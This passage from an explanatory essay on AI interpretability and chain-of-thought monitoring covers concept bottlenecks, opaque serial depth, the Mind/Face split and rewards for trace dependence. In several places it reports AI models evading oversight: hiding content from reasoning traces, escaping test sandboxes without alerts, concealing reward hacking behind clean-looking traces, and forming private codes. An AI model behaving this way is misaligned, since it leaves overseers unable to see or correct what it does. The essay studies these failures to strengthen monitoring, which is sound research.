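Named concepts supply most of the logit in the first case and little of it in the second. In the third, the known and learned parts cancel, so the residual supplies the whole net logit. With a share of 89.3%, named concepts could therefore contribute anywhere from almost nothing to 89.3%.

The training method makes the second case plausible. The reconstruction loss trains the learned concepts to capture whatever the known ones miss, so the combined share could be high even if the known concepts contributed little. Instruction tuning also increased the overlap between the two parts, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the independence loss scale, while the combined share rose.

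The learned concepts can sometimes be read too. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) interprets them after training by listing the tokens each one makes more likely. Some have an obvious theme, such as British spellings or typographic errors. On a measure of coherence computed from the model, most learned concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones, though a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. But naming a learned concept after training is much like interpreting the internal features of an ordinary model, and the name describes only the tokens the concept makes more likely.

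The announcement also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This intervention is better evidence than the share, and it suggests that the concept module as a whole holds most of what those tests require. A similar test could separate the effects of the two kinds of concept by removing only the known part, or by replacing it with the known part from another text.

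Such a test would have to hold the residual fixed. Because the residual is defined as h − k − u, recalculating it after changing k would restore the original h, and the prediction would stay the same. The division also doesn't limit what an intact model can pass to its scoring layer, because the three parts always add up to the hidden state an ordinary model would use, whether or not the concepts mean anything. Only the losses and the disruption of the residual in training can push the model to put information into the concepts. Guide Labs dropped the residual at a rate of 10% during pretraining and 30% afterwards.

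### Training without a residual

An earlier description of the design, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no separate residual. It gives the hidden state passed to the scoring layer as k + u, so every prediction has to go through a known or learned concept.

Madsen and colleagues tested this version in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the model's validation loss was worse throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with a residual. Guessing would score 0.25, so the gain over guessing was only about half as large, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

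The concept share was 100% in the version without a residual, but only because the formula's numerator and denominator are equal without E, however poor the concepts are. The share would also be 100% if every prediction came from the learned concepts and none from the named ones.

Some of the lost accuracy may be due to a separate design choice made to save memory. Guide Labs built the vectors of all the learned concepts from 256 basic directions, while the hidden state in this smaller model has 2,304 dimensions. The learned concepts therefore can't reproduce most hidden states, and without a residual, the model loses whatever they and the known concepts miss. In another experiment, giving each learned concept an unrestricted vector raised the concept share from about 80% to 90% with no clear change in language ability. A residual may matter less in a model with unrestricted vectors, but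 such a model needs many more parameters.

These results also differ from those for the finished 8-billion-parameter model, where removing the residual had a small effect. That test involved no retraining, and the models differ in size and amount of training, so it doesn't show how well an 8-billion-parameter model would do if it were trained without a residual.

### Does changing a concept change the text?

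Guide Labs also tested whether users can steer the model towards a concept. It added the concept's vector to the hidden state in many layers, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. The table gives averages over 72 concepts:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
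| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering made the model's text express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. Further training therefore included phases that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and choosing words associated with it.

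These tests show that a concept's vector can influence the text. They are weaker evidence that predictions made without steering depend on the concept's activation, because adding vectors to hidden states also steers ordinary language models. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct language-model errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

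The concept module does not seem to make the model much less capable. In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that those with the module improved with scale in much the same way as those without it. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those six used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect.

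### Choosing where a network learns something

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, controls where a network stores what it learns. A developer labels some training examples and assigns each label to a region of the network. The network processes every example normally, but the training program multiplies the gradients by a mask before updating the weights. In the simplest version, the mask is 1 in the assigned region and 0 elsewhere, so only that region learns from the example. If a developer assigns all the examples about dangerous viruses to one region, deleting that region should remove much of what the network learned from them.

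Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits. Images of 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through one half of its code, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other half. The researchers then trained a new decoder that received just one half. It reconstructed the digits assigned to that half well and the others poorly. This is a better test than cutting off half the code from the old decoder, because the new decoder could learn any available way to recover the other digits.

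The method depends on the labels, because the rest of the network can learn from any examples about viruses that are unlabeled. Many skills are also useful for several kinds of example, so deleting a region may remove too much or too little. Knowing where information is stored doesn't make it readable. The half of the code that holds the digits 0 to 4 is still a list of unnamed numbers, and a region meant for one subject could store its information in a form people can't read.

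### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, use text as the code. One model writes a text about a language model's internal activations, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training favours texts that make the reconstruction more accurate. The approach needs no fixed list of concepts, because the text can mention anything that words can express.

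The reconstruction objective rewards the writer for including information, since a text that was the same for every activation would allow only one reconstruction. It doesn't require the information to be true. Suppose the writer describes every user who asks about chemistry as a doctor. The second model can learn which activations tend to go with the word "doctor" and reconstruct them well, although many of those users are not doctors. Fluent writing doesn't guarantee that the words keep their ordinary meanings either. In the image game of Lazaridou and colleagues, people had written every caption, yet the trained pair still used the captions with private meanings.

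An accurate reconstruction shows that the text is informative to the second model, but researchers need to test separately whether the text is true. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should leave the reconstruction almost unchanged, unless the second model relies on word choice or punctuation. Researchers can also check statements in the text against known facts, such as what the prompt contained, though this can't confirm statements about reasoning that left no other trace.

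The original model computes from its activations and does not use the text description, even when the description is accurate. Researchers can make the model's output depend on the text by replacing the activations with ones reconstructed from it and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the text held enough information to produce it, but may have encoded that information in a way that doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the words. Editing the text before reconstruction is a stricter test. If changing "doctor" to "teacher" makes the model answer as it would for a teacher, the word has its ordinary meaning in that case.

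## What follows for oversight that reads only one part of a model?

AI developers increasingly use monitors, often other language models, that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can judge what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working properly, from evidence such as its actions and outputs. A chain of thought is good evidence only if it affects the answer and its words have their ordinary meaning.

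The earlier cases of collapse suggest an argument for doubting that it will stay good evidence:

1. Developers train the monitored part and the unmonitored part on the same outcome.
2. The unmonitored part can do the task without the monitored part.
3. Nothing in training rewards passing the work through the monitored part.

If all this is true, the monitored part may become text that looks like the basis for an answer but has no effect on it.

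### Do both parts train on the same outcome?

Reasoning traces are mostly trained in the same way as the retrievers and selectors that collapsed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning treats the trace much like internal activations. The trace has no target of its own and changes only through its contribution to a rewarded answer.

Their starting points were different, though. An untrained retriever returns useless documents, so its reader learns to ignore them. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text, where the steps of an argument usually help predict its conclusion, so the model's answers already depend on what it has written. Later training can weaken this kind of dependence, as instruction tuning eventually weakened Llama2-7B's reliance on supplied passages.

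A monitored part can have little effect on a model's answers even when it has its own training target. The bird classifier with 500 residual numbers learned from labelled concepts and predicted them well, but correcting those predictions hardly changed its answers.

### Can the unmonitored part manage alone?

What follows depends on the task. DeepSeek-R1 could answer many recall questions before it wrote anything, but its early answers to graduate-level science questions were much worse.

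Even when a model can't do a task without written reasoning, it may be able to make some decisions within the task without any. For example, a model might need 20,000 words of reasoning to write a program, but none to decide to make the program pass only the known tests instead of solving the general problem. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could then miss the decision it is meant to catch.

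### Does training reward use of the monitored part?

Training rewards a model for using its trace when doing so leads to better answers. If a model is right 90% of the time with its trace and 30% without it, reinforcement learning strongly favours using the trace. If the figures are 90% and 89%, the advantage is so small that noise could hide it. Whether training rewards using the trace therefore depends mostly on how well the unmonitored part does without it, so the claim that nothing rewards use adds little to the argument.

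Some training objectives directly discourage a model from using one of its components. A VAE's objective penalises each nat of information in its code, and a developer who penalises long traces discourages written reasoning in a similar way. If the penalty for a trace is equivalent to losing two percentage points of accuracy and the trace adds only one, the model scores better on the objective without the trace.

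### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument shows that a component may collapse into a trivial role, not that it will. When both routes give the same reward, training doesn't favor either, and the result depends on where the model starts and which route it learns faster. OpenVLA-OFT learned to use its instructions on the Spatial tasks, although a similar model had learned those tasks from images alone. Its success rate fell by a third to a half when the instructions were in another language.

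The argument also doesn't account for the danger that a necessary trace can still mislead its reader. In the thyroid diagnoses, for example, Qwen3-8B's traces omitted the influence of the patient's sex.

The analogy with small models is weakest where it depends on how they were trained. Gradients pass directly through a VAE's code, while a language model samples words and learns from the reward that follows. The proofs about competing inputs concern one-layer encoders trained from small random weights. Experiments on language models, such as those on the lazy planner and reasoner, are a closer match, but they used models far smaller than the ones developers most need to monitor. As with the small models, though, a good score can't show whether a language model is using its trace.

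### How much can a model do between readable steps?

One way to limit what the unmonitored part can do alone is to limit its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this by breaking a network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

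In an ordinary language model, information from a late layer can return to an early layer only through a token. If we count tokens as readable, the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however long the trace is. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write some of them down.

Finding the shallowest computation equivalent to a given network is usually too hard, so researchers calculate an upper bound on its depth instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained bounds of 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

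Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give more precise rules for what counts as a readable step. Their estimate for a standard transformer is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context + 17),

where width is the number of values in the hidden state and context is the number of tokens. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is

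60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the context adds only 60 to this figure and doubling the width adds 240, but doubling the number of layers doubles it. According to Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues work, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

Changing the architecture can raise the depth much faster. If the same model took six latent reasoning steps, its depth would be 6 × 5,160 = 30,960, and with 1,000 steps it would exceed 5 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token, also gets deeper with every loop. Two passes through all 60 layers give a depth of 10,320, while two passes through a block of 30 layers give 5,160, the same as one pass through all 60.

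Under Redwood's rules, a readable step must produce text, and the model must have learned what its tokens mean from human material such as prose or code. Developers must not pass gradients back through the text or add tokens that lack such a meaning. The descriptions written by natural language autoencoders don't count if strong training has pushed them to encode activations. Developers can apply these rules before training a model, because the depth depends only on the model's architecture, training recipe and intended use.

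Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's measured depth, even if it makes the trace illegible. Depth also can't show whether the model uses its trace, whether the words mean what they seem to, or how much the model does in one pass, since a computation 5,160 operations deep can do an enormous amount of work in parallel. The measure can also be too high. Redwood Research considers its figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro inflated by long chains of operations that do very little computing. A high depth doesn't show that a model has long hidden chains of reasoning, though a low depth rules them out.

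### What developers and testers reported in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their traces, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Control was weaker in models with more post-training. OpenAI thought such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

By November the company was more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) assessed monitorability indirectly, through what models can do without a reasoning trace and how well they can control a trace's contents. Models did better without a trace when their base model predicted text better, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their traces. The researchers call both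 measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

AISI reached a similar view from its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the weakening had come faster than AISI expected.

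According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though this was still difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

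Another of AISI's tests used a monitor that read only a model's actions, not its reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes (isolated environments meant to restrict a model), 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the restrictions without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which it refused. Even so, the result suggests that a monitor that reads only a model's actions can't simply replace one that reads its reasoning.

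The causes are less certain than the observations. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between how well base models predict text and what the finished models can do without a reasoning trace. Newer models differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

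These findings make it more plausible that the unmonitored part can work without the monitored one, but they don't show that it usually does. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without a trace may still use one when allowed to, and only an intervention on that trace can show whether it does.

### Separating the reasoner from the presenter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed dividing the work of answering users between two models, the Mind and the Face. He originally called the Mind the Shoggoth, after a fictional monster. The Mind is the main model, which reasons at length and reaches a conclusion. The Face reads the reasoning and the conclusion, then writes the answer that users see.

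The split is meant to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good. Human raters may reward flattery or a confident tone. If one set of weights writes both the trace and the answer, training on those ratings can also change the trace. With separate weights, the Face can learn the presentation while overseers read the Mind's less polished text. Running two models of equal size at every token would at most double the compute needed to generate text.

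Either model could become trivial. If the Face sees the user's question and can answer it alone, it may ignore the Mind, like the reader that ignored its retriever. Overseers would then be reading reasoning that had no effect, and the Mind would get no useful training signal from the Face's answers. A weak Face reduces this risk on hard questions but not on easy ones. The Face could also collapse by copying the Mind's conclusion word for word. Answers would stay as accurate, but the raters would be judging the Mind's own words, which the split was meant to prevent.

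If the two models train together, they could also develop a private code, with the Mind choosing phrases that lead the Face to write highly rated answers. One proposed defence is a third model that paraphrases the reasoning before the Face reads it. In *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that the paraphraser would need to vary its wording enough to destroy any hidden pattern, and that such patterns must not be able to steer the paraphraser itself.

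Demski's more basic objection is that, although nobody trains the Mind to deceive, training favours reasoning that helps the Face deceive if the Face earns rewards that way. If developers later discard the Face and train the Mind to be honest, some of what the Mind learned about deception might survive without appearing in its trace.

Demski also asks what developers would do with a worrying trace. If they train the Mind to stop writing such things, they may lose the warning and keep the behaviour. If they don't, they have to throw the model away, but he expects commercial pressure to make them excuse the result instead. He therefore thinks the split is "great as a science experiment" but makes little sense as a safety method for deployed systems. He grants that a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none.

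His question about worrying traces applies to any monitor whose findings stay out of training, not just to this proposal. Developers can still respond to a warning by delaying a release, or by returning to an earlier version of the model and changing its training data, but the split doesn't ensure that they will.

### What different designs buy and cost

| Design | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove bypasses | Answers can depend on the input only through the monitored part | Lower accuracy if that part can't hold enough; private codes remain possible |
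| Limit unmonitored capacity | Hard tasks require the monitored part | Gives up some capability; easy decisions can still go unwritten |
| Train or freeze parts separately | Parts can't adapt to each other's private codes | More training, and parts that may work together less well |
| Check use after every training stage | Developers can see when use declines | More testing; finds a problem without preventing it |

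A developer could remove the bypass from a reasoning model by having a second model write the answer from the trace alone. The trace would then have to repeat every relevant detail of the question, which could make it much longer. Removing the bypass could also reduce accuracy. In the bird experiment, a classifier limited to predicted concepts was 19 percentage points less accurate than one that also had a residual path. Nor would removing it ensure that the words in the trace have their ordinary meaning, since a selector can reveal a review's class by selecting a comma.

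A limit on unmonitored capacity is easier to apply to current designs. A developer can avoid latent reasoning and extra loops, and publish the model's opaque serial depth. But if better pretraining lets models do more in one pass, fewer tasks each year will require a reasoning trace under the same limit. A developer who relies on the limit would have to keep measuring what the model can do without a reasoning trace.

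Freezing the part that reads the trace stops it from learning new meanings for the reasoner's words. This is similar to making a verifier commit to its rule before the prover responds. The reasoner can still learn to exploit any weaknesses in the frozen part. A language model trained only on a frozen critic's predictions improved at first and then lost the gain.

Developers need to check at every stage of training because a model's use of its reasoning trace can rise and fall while its ordinary scores improve. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* studies how monitorability changes with pretraining, reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other developers can run similar tests. Good results would show that a monitor can learn something from the trace,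 but a trace can also predict an answer that it didn't affect, so developers also need to swap or edit traces and see whether the answers change.

For existing models, combining limited depth with regular interventions looks most practical. Removing the bypass gives the strongest guarantee of dependence, but the evidence on its drawbacks comes from image classifiers and a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

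### Can training reward use without rewarding its appearance?

If the model might stop using the trace, an obvious remedy is to reward it for using the trace, but it may instead learn to look as if it does.

Rewarding what a trace looks like can backfire. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which the trace was visible to whatever assigned the reward. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended, rose by a relative 26% in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the trace hidden, that share stayed about the same.

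Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward dependence instead of appearance. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. For each one, they compare the probability of its answer given its own trace with the average probability given all 16 traces:

reward = log p(answer | question, own trace) − log [average of p(answer | question, each trace)].

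If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with its own trace and 0.3 averaged over traces, the reward is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, before scaling. If the model ignores its traces, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The calculation doesn't need a monitor or labels for bad behaviour.

Rewarding traces that change the answer when swapped is an imperfect way to measure whether a model uses them to reason. If all 16 traces work through a sum correctly and reach 70, swapping them changes nothing and the reward is zero, even if the model couldn't find the answer without writing a trace. Conversely, a model could settle on an answer internally, state it at the start of the trace and then copy it. The reward would be high, although the trace would contain none of the reasoning behind the answer. Anwar and colleagues recognise this risk but did not see such copying in their experiments.

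A trace can also determine the answer without containing the information a monitor needs. Suppose it provides 3 bits of information about a program, all about which algorithm the program uses and none about whether it cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the trace adds about the behaviour being monitored. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If I is zero, there is no gain, however much the trace affects the rest of the program.

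The experimental results are still encouraging. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model could earn the task reward by giving any negative number as its answer. When it was also trained to satisfy a monitor, it learned to write convincing mathematics but still give a negative number. Adding the reward for dependence reduced this behaviour. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, later applied the reward to three models that had been deliberately trained to produce traces that were harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

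A developer who uses such a reward needs other tests that are not used in training. One is to change one fact in the trace and see whether the answer changes as a human reader would expect. A model that only copies a stated conclusion would fail, because its answer would stay the same. But if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, the test becomes a training target too, and passing it is weaker evidence than it was the first time.
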